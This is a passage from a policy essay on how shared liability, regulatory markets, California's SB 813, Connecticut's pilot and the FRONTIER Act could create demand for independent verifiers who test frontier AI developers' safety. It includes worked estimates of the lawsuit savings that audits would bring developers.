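Developers could not create this system by contract alone, because a contract binds only those who sign it. The most reckless developer could refuse to join, and a careful one would have little to gain by taking on its rivals' debts. Under current law, both are better off leaving the excess with the victims. A statute could make every frontier developer take part, set the shares and give someone the power to collect the money. It could also exempt safety agreements from competition law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal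 anyway, but that an explicit exemption would remove the doubt.

The nuclear industry gives some reason to doubt that shared liability would be enough. In 1975, Congress made US reactor operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but collected the money only after an accident. According to Trout, the operators did not form a mutual insurer or an effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island. AI developers might also ignore a charge they hoped never to pay. If their shares depended on computing power and revenue but not test results, they could not reduce them by testing more, which could further weaken the incentive to test. The system would also do little if courts rarely held developers liable.

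### Four laws that would create customers for verifiers

Governments can also create demand for testing by approving private verifiers and requiring developers to hire them or rewarding those that do. The main schemes differ in how much they offer developers.

| Scheme | Who chooses the verifier? | What does the developer gain? | What remains private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The developer, from a licensed list | It meets a legal duty and can choose between competing methods | The verifiers' methods and prices |
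| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | Evidence that may help in a lawsuit | The decision to hire a verifier, the contract and usually the results |
| Connecticut's pilot | The company, from up to five approved verifiers | Some help in court, but not full protection | The decision to take part and the verifiers' work |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, from a licensed list | It meets a legal duty | The verifiers' methods, once the government has approved them |

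*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) develops the idea behind most of these laws. Hadfield and Clark first proposed it for AI in 2019. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a low rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator. Hadfield and Clark argue that the government should choose the outcomes because industry should not decide by itself which risks society accepts. The government would also audit the regulators, and would need to be able to tell a good one from a cheap, lenient one.

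California enacted a much smaller reward for certification than it first proposed. In March 2025, SB 813 would have given developers immunity from lawsuits over harm caused by certified AI (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the bill instead offered a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The bill stalled that month. AI Frontiers later described it as having failed, but the legislature had revived it in January 2026, and the governor signed a weaker version on 9 September (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

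Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. The table below illustrates how much weaker this reward is for a developer with a 2% chance each year of facing a $500m lawsuit. The developer would normally lose half the time, so it expects to pay $5m a year. The chances of losing in the table are assumptions.

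| Version of SB 813 | Chance of losing the lawsuit | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, immunity | 0% | $5m |
| May 2025, presumption of care | 20% | $3m |
| September 2026, relevant evidence | 40% | $1m |

If the audit costs $2m a year, the developer buys it under the first two versions but not the third. Immunity creates the most demand but is also the most dangerous reward, because a certified developer no longer has to fear lawsuits over harm that the certifier failed to foresee. Under the final version, the developer still has to fear those lawsuits, and an audit could even be risky for a careless developer, since a victim might use an ignored warning as evidence against it.

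SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, but the state has until January 2028 to write the rules for approving IVOs. Developers may pay their IVO market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any funding changes that bear on its independence, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about a particular developer. Customers may therefore learn that a developer hired an IVO without learning what the IVO found.

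Connecticut's pilot is set out in *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), and the state's consumer protection department will run it. An April analysis of an earlier bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) described verifiers checking compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, followed by an outside evaluation of the programme. Such checks could be useful to ordinary businesses even if they do not test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

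The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create demand for IVOs by requiring some developers to use them. Developers with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI development spending over three years would need an IVO to judge whether their safety plans were good enough. A separate auditor would check whether developers followed their plans, and this requirement would also cover somewhat smaller developers. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists penalties of up to $1m a day for each violation of the bill's reporting and audit rules. A month's delay could therefore cost up to $30m, far more than most audits cost.

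The bill also gives IVOs a reason to be strict. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. Some IVOs might therefore protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem. The bill defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A private body would have to help make that judgement, which is as much political as technical.

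By early December, Congress had not passed the bill. Its revised version would set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### What developers would buy without new laws

Some of this demand already exists. Businesses want reliable models, and some insurers will sell cover for ordinary failures. This market relies on contract and negligence law, because an insurer has little to sell if a developer never has to pay for harm, but it does not need a new law requiring certificates. Trout accepts that the growth of these products makes government intervention harder to justify.

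Demand for tests of catastrophic risks would be much lower. Developers would still commission some to protect themselves and their reputations, but most customers would not pay for them and most insurers exclude the losses. The early nuclear industry had the same problem, and insurers covered power plants only after the government pushed them to. Even though Fathom campaigns for private verification, its *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* acknowledges that voluntary standards bind only companies that choose them, and that oversight gets its force from law that makes someone responsible for harm.

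Ordinary liability law could support more of this testing if courts regularly held developers responsible for disasters. But it would work poorly for losses larger than a developer's assets, and a developer that thought a disaster very unlikely would see little value in protection from lawsuits. A mandate avoids both problems because the developer has to buy the test whatever it believes about the risk. California will provide some evidence of how far a voluntary scheme can go. If frontier developers there hire IVOs mainly to satisfy business customers, the audits will probably focus on the failures those customers fear.
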